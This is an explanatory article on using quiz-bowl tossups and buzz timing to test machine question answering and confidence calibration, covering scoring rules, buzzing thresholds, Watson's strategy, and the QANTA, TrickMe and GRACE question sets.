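# Quiz-bowl questions and buzz timing as a test of machine knowledge and confidence

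## What a quiz-bowl question is and what a buzz reveals

Quiz bowl is a family of team quiz competitions on academic subjects, played mostly at schools and universities. A moderator reads questions aloud to two teams, usually of four players each, and every player has a buzzer. The main type of question is the tossup, a paragraph of clues that all point to one answer. Any player may interrupt at any word to answer. This interruption, called a buzz, cannot be taken back, and the player must answer within seconds, having heard only the prefix, the part of the question read so far. A correct answer earns the team a bonus question, on which teammates may confer and timing does not matter.

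Computer scientists use tossups to test machines because each buzz gives two pieces of information. The answer shows whether the player had identified the thing described. The buzz position, which is how much of the question the moderator had read, shows how little the player needed and hints at how sure the player was. A system that knows a lot but can't tell where its knowledge ends will buzz early and often be wrong, which lowers its buzz precision, the share of its buzzes that are correct. *Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) reports that the average human player on a practice website buzzed with about 65% of the question revealed and was right about 60% of the time.

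### One tossup, clue by clue

Rodriguez and colleagues open with a tossup on Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. Its first sentence describes a character whose dying wish is a glass of wine and who was played by the librettist at the premiere. To answer at this point, a player has to know that Emanuel Schikaneder wrote the libretto and played the bird-catcher Papageno. Neither name appears in the question. In the second sentence, the same character is advised to ring some bells to summon his love. A player who has forgotten the premiere but remembers the plot can answer here.

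The third clue describes a scene near the start of the opera, in which a man who claims to have killed a serpent gets a padlock on his mouth for lying. Anyone who has seen a performance has a fair chance of recognizing it. (The liar is Papageno again, although Rodriguez and colleagues take him for the hero, Tamino.) In the next clue, which names the characters, Tamino must undergo a series of tests to rescue Pamina from Sarastro. Having once read a synopsis is enough to answer from this clue. The last clue, the giveaway, asks for a Mozart opera named after an enchanted woodwind instrument. A player who doesn't know the work can still answer with a rough memory of Mozart's opera titles and the ability to connect "enchanted woodwind" with "magic flute".

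A correct buzz after the first sentence is evidence of detailed knowledge about the opera's first production, while a correct buzz at the giveaway is evidence of very little. An ordinary exam question about Mozart's operas would give both players the same mark. The late buzz is harder to interpret, because a player who waited for the giveaway may have known nothing earlier, or may have thought of Papageno at once and wanted confirmation.

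What a buzz reveals depends on the order of the clues. Quiz-bowl writers call a tossup pyramidal when each clue identifies the answer but is easier than the one before. If "Mozart" came first, the obscure facts about Schikaneder would no longer separate players who know them from players who don't. The order also matters for machines. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that keyword search tends to fail on an opening that avoids telltale words, but names such as "Tamino" and "Mozart" make the end of the question easy. Most systems therefore reach the right answer at some point, and the interesting difference is how early they reach it.

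### Points and penalties

Under the usual American rules, a correct answer earns 10 points. A team that interrupts the question with a wrong answer loses 5 points and its right to answer that tossup. Under the *Gameplay Rules* (2025) of NAQT, a company that supplies questions to tournaments across North America, the moderator then finishes the question for the other team, which loses no points if it also interrupts with a wrong answer. There is also no penalty for a wrong answer after the question ends. A wrong early buzz therefore hurts a team by more than the 5 points it loses, because its opponents can now wait undisturbed for the giveaway and collect their 10.

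Scoring rules vary. NAQT awards 15 points instead of 10 for a correct buzz before a marked point in the text. The Partnership for Academic Competition Excellence (PACE), which runs a national high school championship, awards 20 for an early answer. Its *Game Format Summary* lists no deduction for a wrong interruption, although the team still loses its chance at the question. In the QANTA 2026 contest, where people and computer systems play on mixed teams, the *Human Rules* keep the standard 10 and minus 5, with the stated purpose of discouraging guesses that come too early. Someone who runs such a test has to set these values before the first question and publish them with the results, because a system tuned to a 5-point penalty ought to buzz sooner where there is none, even if it knows no more.

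### Why *Jeopardy!* is a different test

A better-known trivia match between a machine and people took place on *Jeopardy!*, the American television quiz. IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's greatest champions, in an exhibition match that aired in February 2011. *Jeopardy!* players also press a buzzer, but they must wait until the host has finished reading the clue. Anyone who presses too soon is locked out for a fraction of a second.

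When several *Jeopardy!* players know the answer, the fastest to buzz gets to respond. The Watson team called a player's probability of winning a contested buzz "buzzability" (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013, *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*). Watson received an electronic signal when the buzzers opened, while Jennings and Rutter had to watch for a light. Rodriguez and colleagues regard this as a large advantage unrelated to knowledge. They advocate quiz bowl, the rival format, but the rules of *Jeopardy!* support their point.

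*Jeopardy!* tests confidence to some extent, because a wrong answer costs the dollar value of the clue and a player has to judge whether an attempt is worth the risk. But the player makes that judgement once, with the whole clue in view, so the timing of the buzz doesn't show how much of the clue the player needed. The decision can also depend more on the score than on the player's certainty. Tesauro and colleagues describe the "desperation buzz", which a contestant just below half the leader's score may have to make on the last clue to avoid certain defeat. The score can also distort buzzes late in a close quiz-bowl match, and two quiz-bowl players who recognise the same clue at the same moment will still race. But because quiz-bowl players can interrupt the question and its clues come in pyramidal order, the player with deeper knowledge can usually buzz several clues earlier, when a few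 milliseconds do not matter.

### How the game became a task for machines

The format is much older than these systems. Don Reid, a Canadian who had returned from the Second World War, modelled it on morale-building activities for the troops. It reached American radio as *College Bowl* in 1953 and television in 1959. A British company copied it as *University Challenge*, at first without permission. Student organisations and question-writing companies later made the questions more academic and ordered the clues more carefully.

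Jordan Boyd-Graber and colleagues turned quiz bowl into a machine-learning task in 2012, the year after Watson's match. Their public question set held about 8,000 tossups. By 2018 its successor, named QANTA for "Question Answering is Not a Trivial Activity", held about 120,000, along with 3.9 million records of people playing on the practice website. In this task, a computer receives the question word by word, and after each word it either buzzes with its current best answer or waits for one more word.

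Rodriguez and colleagues split the work between two programs, as IBM had done for Watson. The guesser takes the part of the question revealed so far and produces a ranked list of answers. The buzzer uses the guesser's scores and the position in the question to estimate whether the top guess is correct. It can also use signs that the guesser does not, such as how much the top guess has changed. If the top guess jumps from the Hope Diamond to a dinosaur to the Tennis Court Oath within a few words, the latest guess deserves little trust, even if its score is high.

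Separating the guesser from the buzzer makes failures easier to locate. Suppose a system answers the *Magic Flute* tossup only at the giveaway. If *The Magic Flute* was the guesser's top guess from the second sentence on, the buzzer waited too long. If the top guess was still *Don Giovanni* in the fourth sentence, buzzing by then would have given a wrong answer. To measure the best result possible with a given guesser, researchers compare real buzzers with an oracle buzzer, a hypothetical one that answers as soon as the guesser is right and never when it is wrong.

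Current contests treat giving an answer and deciding whether to commit to it as separate tasks, even when one language model does both. QANTA's *Computer Rules* for 2026 require an answer and a separate "commit" or "do not commit" at every decision point. A system may also report a numerical confidence, which the organisers use for analysis but not for scoring.

### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

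How well a system decides when to buzz depends on the quality of its confidence estimates. Confidence is the probability the system assigns to its current guess being correct, and it can be good or bad in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of guesses that are correct. For example, about 70% of the guesses a calibrated system makes with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct guesses from wrong ones, whatever its average level.

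In a hypothetical test, three systems each hear the first half of the same ten tossups and give one guess and one confidence per tossup.

| System | Correct guesses out of 10 | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 8 | 95% | 95% |
| C | 5 | 99% | 80% |

System A always reports 20% confidence and is right 20% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. System B always reports 95% and is right 80% of the time, so it is overconfident. Neither has any discrimination, because each reports the same confidence for right and wrong guesses. System C is the worst calibrated, with an average confidence of 89.5% but only five correct answers in ten, yet its discrimination is flawless. A buzzer that answers only when confidence is above 90% would accept all five of C's correct guesses and none of the wrong ones, as an oracle buzzer would.

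Suppose a correct buzz earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 5, and there is no opponent. Under the same 90% rule, A never buzzes and scores 0, C scores 50, and B buzzes on everything and scores 70. B scores highest because so few of its guesses are wrong, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish those from the correct ones. A points total reflects both knowledge and self-assessment, and differences in knowledge can easily outweigh differences in self-assessment.

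Published results do not always use "calibration" in its usual sense. The 2026 QANTA leaderboard uses it for the average distance between confidence and correctness on each answer to the bonus questions, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This measure rewards accuracy as well as confidence that matches it, so the overconfident System B, with an average error of 0.23, does better than System A, which is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense but has an average error of 0.32.

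A real entry in the same contest resembles System B. In *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning*, Das and Provath (2026) describe a tossup player built on GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap language model. The model gave an answer and a probability of being correct, and the system buzzed only if that probability was at least 90%. It buzzed on 94.2% of the questions, and 72.5% of those buzzes were correct. If the threshold worked as they describe, calibrated confidence would have made at least 90% of the buzzes correct, so the model's stated probabilities were about 17 points too high or more. The gap is approximate because they also mention adjusting the threshold by position in the question, without giving the values. They report that the system still had the highest tossup score on the leaderboard at the time.

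### The claim to be tested

Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) argue that incremental questions are a natural test of calibration, because a player should buzz only when confident and must choose after each clue whether to answer or wait. They make this argument in *GRACE*, a benchmark of tossups written to be hard for language models, and trace it to Boyd-Graber's 2012 work and a follow-up in 2016. A five-sentence tossup offers that choice at least five times, with more evidence each time and the same correct answer throughout, whereas an ordinary test that permits "I don't know" offers it once per question. The organisers of QANTA make the same case for their 2026 contest, writing that tossups reward "knowing when to commit and when to hold back".

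In one match in the GRACE data, the answer to the tossup was Vincent van Gogh's self-portraits. The first sentence described an artist who used genetic material from a relative to clone a certain feature of a man (his ear). GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, buzzed in the second sentence, just after the title of a Japanese print that hangs on the wall in one of the pictures. It answered "Rodin statues" and lost 5 points. The human team waited, heard more of the question and answered correctly for 10 points. The model could also have waited, so its error is more telling than a wrong answer in an exam that required one.

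*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) also uses GRACE and an older set of tossups to track a model's confidence as it receives more information.

System C illustrates a gap in the argument. A buzz shows only that confidence passed some threshold, not what the confidence was or whether the threshold was sensible. With its threshold at 90%, System C would buzz without a mistake even though its stated probabilities were badly wrong. Sung and colleagues in effect concede this, since they use thresholds to make the models buzz in live matches but compute their calibration measure from the raw confidence values. Buzzing tests whether a system can judge when to answer, but whether it also tests calibration in the strict sense depends on what else the tester records.

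## When answering early pays: the points and the probabilities

A sensible buzzing threshold depends on the points at stake and on what the player could gain by waiting. With the usual 10 points for a correct answer and minus 5 for a wrong interruption, a buzz with probability p of being correct scores 10p − 5(1 − p) = 15p − 5 points on average, which breaks even at p = 1/3. A player who is 40% sure therefore gains 1 point on average by buzzing, even though the answer is probably wrong.

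This calculation leaves out the other team. Suppose the opponents answer correctly with probability 0.9 after a wrong interruption. A wrong buzz then loses 5 points and gives the opponents an average of 9, so it lowers the team's margin by an average of 14. A correct buzz raises the margin by 10. If p is the probability that the buzz is correct, its expected value is 10p − 14(1 − p), or 24p − 14, which breaks even at p = 7/12, about 58%.

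A player who stays silent hears another clue and can buzz later, so 1/3 and 7/12 are the wrong thresholds. Both treat waiting as worth zero, as if nobody would score after the player stayed silent. If waiting is worth W points on average, the player should buzz only when 15p − 5 > W, or p > (5 + W)/15. On the score margin, the corresponding threshold is (14 + W)/24.

W is usually positive early in a tossup, which raises the threshold, but it can also be negative. If a player has one last chance to buzz and the opponents will otherwise answer correctly with probability 0.9, staying silent loses an average of 9 points of margin, and the threshold falls to 5/24, about 21%.

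### Working backwards from the last clue

Suppose a tossup has four clues, and a player's best guess has a 40% chance of being right after clue 1, 60% after clue 2, 85% after clue 3 and 97% after clue 4. If the player waits after clue 1, there is a 5% chance that the opponent takes the question before the player can buzz at clue 2. The risk of waiting rises to 15% after clue 2 and 35% after clue 3. Only the player's own points count in this example.

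The value of waiting at clue 1 depends on what the player would do at clue 2, which depends on what they would do at clue 3. The calculation therefore starts at the last clue and works back to the first, a method called backward induction.

At clue 4 there is nothing left to wait for, and a buzz is worth 15 × 0.97 − 5 = 9.55 points. At clue 3 a buzz is worth 7.75 points. That is better than waiting, which is worth 0.65 × 9.55 = 6.21 because the player has only a 65% chance of reaching clue 4. At clue 2 a buzz is worth 4 points, while waiting for clue 3 is worth 0.85 × 7.75 = 6.59. At clue 1 a buzz is worth 1 point, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 6.59 = 6.26. The best plan is to buzz at clue 3, which is worth about 6.3 points to a player at clue 1.

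| Clue | Chance of being right | Value of buzzing | Value of waiting | Confidence needed to buzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.00 | 6.26 | 75% |
| 2 | 60% | 4.00 | 6.59 | 77% |
| 3 | 85% | 7.75 | 6.21 | 75% |
| 4 | 97% | 9.55 | 0 | 33% |

The break-even of one third applies only at the last clue. Before that, the player needs about 75% confidence to answer. A threshold above the break-even is therefore normal. Das and Provath, for example, required 90% confidence under contest scoring with the same break-even.

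Now suppose the player's real chance at clue 1 is 40% but the player believes it is 85%. Buzzing seems to be worth 7.75 points and waiting 6.26, so the player buzzes at once. Buzzing actually earns 1 point on average, about 5.3 less than the best plan. Whether the overconfidence does harm also depends on what the player expects from the next clue. If the same player expected to be 95% sure at clue 2, waiting would seem to be worth 0.95 × 9.25 = 8.8 points, so the player would wait and the overconfidence would do no harm yet.

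Buzzing at clue 3 is still the better plan when the opponent's points are counted. Given the opponent's 0.9 chance of answering correctly after a wrong buzz, buzzing at clue 3 improves the point margin by 3.2 on average, while buzzing at clue 1 reduces it by 4.4.

The example simplifies a real match in three ways. First, it assumes the player knows all the probabilities in advance, whereas a real player cannot tell at clue 1 whether clue 2 will confirm the guess or contradict it. Waiting is therefore at least as valuable in a real match as in the example, because the player can react to the new clue or still follow the fixed plan. Second, the example ignores the opponent's errors. Including them would also favour waiting, since a player whose opponent interrupts with a wrong answer is free to hear the giveaway. Third, it assumes that the opponent's timing is unrelated to the player's progress,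 although a clue that helps one side will often help the other.

### When an early, risky buzz is rational

The next table shows the example recalculated with one change at a time. Its last column gives the confidence above which the player should buzz at clue 1.

| Change to the example | Best clue to buzz at | Chance of being right there | Confidence needed at clue 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 85% | 75% |
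| A wrong buzz costs nothing | 3 | 85% | 69% |
| A wrong buzz costs 20 points | 4 | 97% | 83% |
| A correct buzz at clue 1 or 2 earns 15 points | 2 | 60% | 58% |
| The opponent has an 80% chance of taking the question after every clue | 1 | 40% | 39% |
| The opponent has already answered wrongly, and the player risks no penalty | 4 | 97% | 97% |

With an early bonus like NAQT's, buzzing at clue 2 with a 60% chance of being right is worth 20 × 0.60 − 5 = 7 points on average, slightly more than the 6.59 from waiting. Two in five such buzzes will be wrong even if the player judges every probability perfectly.

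A very strong opponent has a larger effect. When the opponent has an 80% chance of taking the question after every clue, waiting at clue 1 is worth only 0.8 points, so the player should buzz with a 40% chance of being right. But once the opponent has answered wrongly, the player has no reason to hurry and should listen to the end of the question.

The best time to buzz also depends on the match score, even leaving bonus questions aside. A team that is 5 points behind on the last tossup loses if it buzzes wrongly or if nobody answers, so the 5-point penalty no longer matters. A player who is 70% sure at clue 1 should buzz here, although the same player should wait earlier in the match. A team 15 points ahead on the last tossup should never buzz, because it wins by staying silent even if the opponents answer correctly, whereas a wrong buzz would let them draw level.

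Before the last tossup, these calculations maximise average points, and a player who dislikes risk will wait longer than they recommend.

### Buzzing as a decision process

The worked example is a small Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of repeated choices with uncertain results. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and rewards. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so the state must include everything from the past that matters.

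Rodriguez and colleagues describe quiz bowl in this way. A state consists of the text revealed so far, the player's current best guess, and which player, if any, has already buzzed incorrectly. The actions are to buzz and to wait. Rewards come only at the end of the question and depend on who answered correctly first. The value V of a state s is the better of the two options:

V(s) = max { value of buzzing in s, average of V(s′) over the states s′ that can follow waiting }

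In the four-clue example, the state is just the number of clues heard. In a real tossup, every possible text is a separate state and the player doesn't know which words come next, so nobody can fill in the whole table backwards. A program has to learn approximate values from past games or use a simpler rule.

Rodriguez and colleagues leave the match score out of the state, so a buzzer that uses only their states could not learn to take more risks when its team is behind. They mention this kind of play as a subject for future work. They also treat the opponent as a fixed part of the environment, though they acknowledge that people in their exhibition matches usually adapted to the machine, for example to an early version's weakness on popular culture.

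To simplify the problem, they use as their target the oracle buzzer, which ignores the opponent and which they call "locally optimal". They contrast it with an "omnipotent" buzzer that also takes into account what the opponent will do. Suppose the guesser is right from clue 2 on and the opponent will interrupt with a wrong answer at clue 3. The oracle buzzer answers at clue 2 and gains 10 points. The omnipotent buzzer waits until the opponent has lost 5 points and then answers, which improves the margin by 15. Answering as soon as the guesser is right is therefore not always the best play, even when the answer is certain to be correct.

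Rodriguez and colleagues train their buzzer to imitate the oracle. At each word, the training label is "buzz" if the guesser's top answer is correct and "wait" if it isn't. The trained program buzzes when its output exceeds 0.5. This avoids estimating the value of waiting, but it can lose points. In the four-clue example, a perfectly calibrated buzzer with a 50% threshold would answer at clue 2 and earn 3.8 points on average, compared with the 6.3 available.

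They also tested a simpler buzzer that applied a tuned threshold to the guesser's raw probability. It buzzed far too readily early in the question and had a quiz-bowl score of −9.98 on their validation questions. With the same guesser, the best trained buzzer scored −1.01 and the oracle scored 2.19. The trained buzzer also used a fixed threshold and did better because its confidence estimates were better, so the result is little evidence against fixed thresholds.

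### Learning how an opponent plays

*Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) tested how much a program that decides when to buzz gains from knowing its opponent. The program was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward. The data came from Protobowl, a website where people play quiz bowl, and covered 37,700 questions and 3,610 players. Some players buzzed early with varying accuracy, while others waited and made fewer mistakes.

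All the buzzers received the same guesser's probabilities for 1,045 possible answers, the probabilities from the previous step, the number of words revealed, and whether a wrong buzz had already occurred. They differed in what they could learn about opponents:

- DQN-self learned without opponents. It received 10 points for a correct buzz and lost 15 for a wrong one, and it lost 10 for waiting when the guess was right and received 15 for waiting when it was wrong. With these rewards, buzzing is better than waiting when the guess has more than a 60% chance of being right.
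- DQN-world learned from the actual game payoffs against many opponents, without any information to tell one opponent from another.
- The two DRON buzzers also saw how many questions the current opponent had answered, the opponent's average buzz position and the opponent's error rate. DRON-concat fed this record into a single network. DRON-MOE used it to weight the advice of three smaller networks, which could specialise in different kinds of opponent.

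| Buzzer | Average reward, all opponents | Average reward, latest buzzers | Early wrong buzzes, latest buzzers | Missed chances, latest buzzers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN-self | 0.80 | −1.97 | 38% | 7% |
| DQN-world | 0.95 | −1.01 | 30% | 9% |
| DRON-concat | 1.04 | 0.81 | 19% | 12% |
| DRON-MOE | 1.29 | 0.56 | 22% | 10% |

Against the "latest buzzers", opponents who usually waited until at least 75% of the question was out, DRON-concat made half as many early wrong buzzes as DQN-self, but it missed a few more chances to buzz correctly before the opponent. Both programs used the same guesser, so much of DQN-self's error rate came from buzzing earlier than it needed to. A tester who saw only the wrong answers could easily have blamed the guesser.

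The improvement was uneven. Against opponents who buzzed in the first quarter of the question, DRON-MOE did no better than DQN-self, and both lost points. All four buzzers also lost points against opponents who typically buzzed between the halfway point and three-quarters. About 18,000 test episodes involved opponents who buzzed in the second quarter, but only about 2,000 involved the slower groups, so the figures for slow opponents are less reliable.

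On a biology tossup whose answer was "ribosome", DRON-MOE almost always buzzed just before its opponent. When the opponent had already answered wrongly, DRON-MOE waited longer, while the other programs still buzzed early. Through trial and error, DRON-MOE had learned the rule in the last row of the payoff table, that a player with no remaining rival loses nothing by waiting for more clues.

### Watson's threshold

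*Jeopardy!* players cannot buzz in the middle of a clue, so waiting brings no new information. But a player who stays silent may lose the chance to score to an opponent. Tesauro and colleagues set Watson's default threshold near 50%. A correct answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so answering at 50% confidence leaves Watson's own score unchanged on average. Several former contestants who played practice games against Watson thought this threshold too low, because a wrong answer also gave an opponent another chance to score.

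Tesauro and colleagues replied that the opponents also have a chance to score when Watson stays silent. Their calculation uses the probability of winning the whole game. Let G be the gain in that probability from a correct answer, and let N be the change if the player stays silent, which is negative against good opponents. A wrong answer costs G and then also exposes the player to N, as the others get their chance. With confidence c, buzzing is at least as good as silence when

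cG + (1 − c)(N − G) ≥ N, which gives c ≥ G/(2G − N).

In their simulations of average contestants, G was 3.25 percentage points and N was about −0.9 for a $1,000 clue early in the game, which gives a threshold of 44%. They kept Watson's threshold at 50% anyway, partly because Watson was slightly overconfident in that range and partly because many of its wrong answers would have revealed the right one to its opponents.

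The confidence threshold for buzzing rises sharply once another player has answered wrongly. In simulations of human contestants on $1,000 clues, it went from 44% to about 67% after one wrong answer and 78% after two. Players tend to miss the same clues, so a rival's mistake suggests that the clue is harder than it looked. By this reasoning, a quiz-bowl player should also become less sure after an opponent's wrong buzz, unless the wrong answer was the main alternative to their own.

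The match score could move Watson's threshold much further. In one hypothetical case, the last clue was worth $2,000 and the opponents had $13,000 and $6,600. Watson's threshold was 12% if it had just under $13,000, because a lucky guess could move it into first place. With just over $13,000, it already led and could lose that lead by answering wrong, so the threshold was 65%. In a practice game, Watson had $28,000 and its closest rival had $13,500 before the last clue, which was worth $800. The threshold fell to zero because a correct answer would have guaranteed a win and a wrong one would have left Watson no worse off than not answering.

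Tesauro and colleagues found such thresholds by the same backward reasoning as in the four-clue example, applied to the clues left in the match. They valued the position with no clues left, then the position with one left, and so on. The exact calculation was too slow for live play with two or more clues remaining, so for the last five clues Watson worked back a single step and estimated the later positions by simulating the rest of the game many times.

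### The older theory of when to stop

The general problem of when to stop collecting evidence is older than either game. Abraham Wald, a statistician working for the American war effort, developed his sequential probability ratio test in 1943 and published it in 1945. One use was deciding whether to accept or reject a batch of manufactured goods without inspecting more items than necessary.

The test compares two hypotheses, such as "this batch is good" and "this batch is bad". After each observation, the tester divides the probability of the results so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other. The tester keeps taking observations until this ratio reaches an upper or lower limit. For error rates of 5% in both directions, the limits are roughly 19 and 1/19. If the hypotheses were equally likely at the start, a ratio of 19 means 95% confidence. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz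 proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

In Wald's problem the limits can stay fixed because every observation carries the same penalty, comes from the same source, and can always be followed by another. In a tossup, by contrast, the risk from the opponent changes from clue to clue, the clues become easier, and the question ends. A tossup also has thousands of possible answers instead of two.

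A fixed threshold can still work well on many tossups. In the four-clue example, the confidence needed to buzz stays between 75% and 77% until the last clue, so a player with a constant threshold of 77% would buzz at clue 3, as in the best plan. But a player who reaches clue 4 only 50% sure would stay silent under this rule, even though a buzz would earn 2.5 points on average.

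## Writing and checking the questions

An early correct buzz shows deep knowledge only if the tossup is pyramidal. Even the first clue must fit only one answer, and the clues must become easier for machines as well as for people. The giveaway must be easy enough for nearly everyone to answer.

### How a tossup fails

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024) gives "What is a capital of Georgia?" as an example of an ambiguous question, since both Atlanta and Tbilisi are right. Suppose a tossup opens with a clue like this and the moderator accepts only Tbilisi. A player who knows only the American state answers "Atlanta" and loses 5 points, although the answer fits the clue. A player who knows both Georgias has to guess or wait, so the player most likely to earn 10 points is one who knows only the country. A tester will also record a confident "Atlanta" as an overconfident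 error, even though the question writer is at fault.

Players call a wrong interruption a "neg", and Rodriguez and colleagues report that players mock misleading openings as "neg bait". QBWiki, an encyclopedia of the game, includes accurate, non-misleading clues in its definition of "pyramidal", because trick clues penalize players who know more.

A clue can lead to a wrong answer without being ambiguous. A GRACE tossup on the novelist Alice Walker mentions her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", but the clue describes the visitor, so only Walker fits. Another GRACE tossup, about fish as a Buddhist symbol, may be ambiguous. Sung and colleagues list it among the questions with several plausible answers, on which models were worst calibrated, and note that other animals also have symbolic meanings in Buddhism. If one of those animals also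 fits the early clues, naming it is a reasonable guess.

If an early clue is too easy, the later clues reveal nothing more about what a program knows. *Trick Me If You Can* (Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018) prints a tossup on *Madama Butterfly* whose first sentence names the aria "Un Bel Di". A simple program answers as soon as it reaches those words, before the clues about the consul Sharpless and the maid Suzuki. A single word can also give away the answer. In the paper's data, "martensite" appears only in questions about steel, so a program can answer by linking the two words without knowing any metallurgy. Quiz-bowl writers call overused clues "stock" and save them for the end.

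The clues in a pyramidal tossup get easier for people as the question goes on, but they may not get easier for a machine. Few people memorise every song in every opera, for example, while a program can store them all. QANTA's organisers made this point in 2018 when they asked the public for new questions, explaining that writers order the clues by what people find hard. In live matches run by Wallace and colleagues, human accuracy on ordinary tossups rose fastest in the second half of the question, while the leading computer system already did well in the first.

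A tossup that nobody answers counts as the writer's failure. Colorado Quiz Bowl's *What are "Pyramidal" Questions?* includes a tossup on *Slaughterhouse-Five* that ends with a giveaway containing an entire one-line question on the same book, so the long version is no harder to answer by the end. In a machine test, the giveaway also works as a control. If a system fails on it, the tester has to find out whether the system lacked the knowledge, misunderstood what form the answer should take, or was given a bad question.

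### Tournament archives

A tester can take questions from tournament archives or commission new ones. The three best-documented sets differ greatly in size and purpose.

| | QANTA dataset | TrickMe | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 119,247 | 1,213 | 243 |
| Sentences | over 650,000 | 6,541 | 1,236 |
| Purpose | Human tournaments | Defeating a search program or a small neural network | Defeating GPT-3.5 |
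| Records of play | 3.9 million from a practice website | A human-only event and live matches | Live matches and a survey of 15 players |

The QANTA dataset comes from public databases of tournament questions going back to 1997. Competitors or hired professionals write the questions, and subject experts edit them. The supply grows by about 10,000 questions a year. Tournament rules also require variety. For example, one organisation's guidelines require literature questions to cover American, British, European and world writing, and allow no more than one work from after 1990. The archive still leans towards American and European history and literature.

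Rodriguez and colleagues started with 132,849 questions and set aside 13,602, mostly because the answer had no matching Wikipedia page ("ways Sean Bean has died in films", for instance). Restricting answers to Wikipedia titles lets a program mark them, but it removes some of the more inventive questions.

The play records come from 89,477 users, who practised 5.1 million times. Rodriguez and colleagues kept only each player's first attempt at a question and dropped anyone who had played fewer than 20 questions. The records include 90,611 questions that at least five people had played, so a tester can often see where in a tossup people began to answer correctly. If many of them did so in the first sentence, the opening was too easy. However, the website's marking was lenient. In the sample record that Rodriguez and colleagues print, the site accepted "atlanta" for Atalanta, the huntress of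 Greek myth.

The test questions came from championships held in 2015 or later. None of five early guessers exceeded 10% accuracy on them after the first sentence, and the best reached 54.5% by the end of the question. Sung and colleagues wrote GRACE partly because they found these public questions too easy for modern language models.

### Writing against a machine

Wallace and colleagues asked quiz-bowl writers for tossups that people could answer and computers could not. Their set, usually called TrickMe, appeared in a journal in 2019. As a writer typed, an interface displayed the target program's five best guesses, marked where the top guess became correct, and highlighted the words that most influenced the program. The writer then reworded the question to keep the program wrong for as long as possible.

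In one example, the answer is Johannes Brahms. The writer's first draft mentions Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms some pieces, and the program answers correctly because Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article. The writer replaces the name with "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", and the program answers Chopin instead. Later the writer adds the title "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", and the program answers correctly again, so the writer translates the title into German.

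A check of 100 questions found paraphrased clues in 38%, clues new to the programs in 26% and clues that required several steps of reasoning in 25%. One question described President Bill Clinton as a man "edited to appear in the film 'Contact'", and the neural network guessed the actor Don Cheadle. Such a clue is fair if it is true of no other possible answer. The writer has to check this, because a program's wrong answer doesn't show that the clue is fair.

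Adding a clue can also make a question harder for a machine. The neural network recognised Tiananmen Square from a clue about the *World Economic Herald*, a Shanghai newspaper. When the question's writer added an unfamiliar clue about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster of communist leaders, the network no longer recognised the newspaper clue.

### GRACE, step by step

Sung and colleagues recruited six writers and ten editors through a quiz-bowl forum. Every editor had written for at least three tournaments. They worked as follows:

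1. A writer drafts a tossup of about five sentences, with the hardest clue first.
2. After each sentence, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, receives the text so far and returns a guess and a confidence. The interface marks the sentence at which the model would buzz.
3. The writer revises any sentence that lets GPT-3.5 find the answer too soon. Its guess should stay wrong until the penultimate sentence or later, and if it does guess correctly before then, its confidence should be low. Clues that draw a confident wrong answer are welcome.
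4. The writer, an editor for the subject and the head editor check that the facts are right and the clues unambiguous. They also use their experience to judge whether most people could answer by the end.
5. Teams play the finished questions in live matches, which gives the organisers one more chance to find ambiguous or unanswerable clues.

One tossup with the answer "three" originally had the clue "This number of characters appear in the name of a Chinese classic", which GPT-3.5 answered correctly. The final version instead describes the classic by its opening, which says that people are born naturally good. Someone who studied the *Three Character Classic* as a child can recognise the line, but GPT-3.5 could not. The revision probably helped human players, because Chinese classics have titles of various lengths and the original clue did not identify which one it meant.

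The interface used a separate classifier, trained on archive tossups, to decide where the model would buzz. Its inputs included GPT-3.5's confidence, the sentence number and the presence of the words "10 points", which traditionally introduce the giveaway.

The process missed some problems. One GRACE tossup, on "I think, therefore I am", refers to a book by Jacques Derrida partly titled for that statement. Derrida's text was a lecture that he published as an essay, so the clue could mislead a player trying to recall a book. Sung and colleagues use this tossup as an example of poor model calibration. Another tossup, on Brooklyn, on which models did well, names the neighbourhood of Midwood in its first sentence, which nearly gives away the answer to anyone who knows the map of New York.

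### The bias against the filtering model

Filtering clues with one model can produce very different scores for models that recognised equally many clues before filtering. Suppose writers have 100 candidate clues, and three models recognise 40 each. The writers keep only the 60 clues the first model misses, so it scores zero. The second model resembles the first and recognises 30 of the same clues, so it gets 10 of the remaining 60, or 17%. The third model's knowledge is unrelated to the first's. Only 16 of its 40 clues overlap, so it gets 24 of the 60, or 40%.

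TrickMe is evidence that the choice of filter matters. Writers wrote 807 of its questions against a search program and 406 against a neural network. Questions that fooled the search program also fooled the neural networks, including one that no writer had targeted. That network's accuracy on complete questions fell from 54.1% to 32.4% in the first round. But the questions written against the neural network hardly affected the search program. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the network was more sensitive to phrasing and the search program to particular words.

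GRACE's scores for GPT-3.5 would therefore be a poor measure of that model's general knowledge, and models that share its training data or tendencies may also score lower than they should. GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same company, so they probably share some of GPT-3.5's weaknesses. The size of this effect is unclear because Sung and colleagues compare GRACE's difficulty with that of TrickMe, which is also a filtered set.

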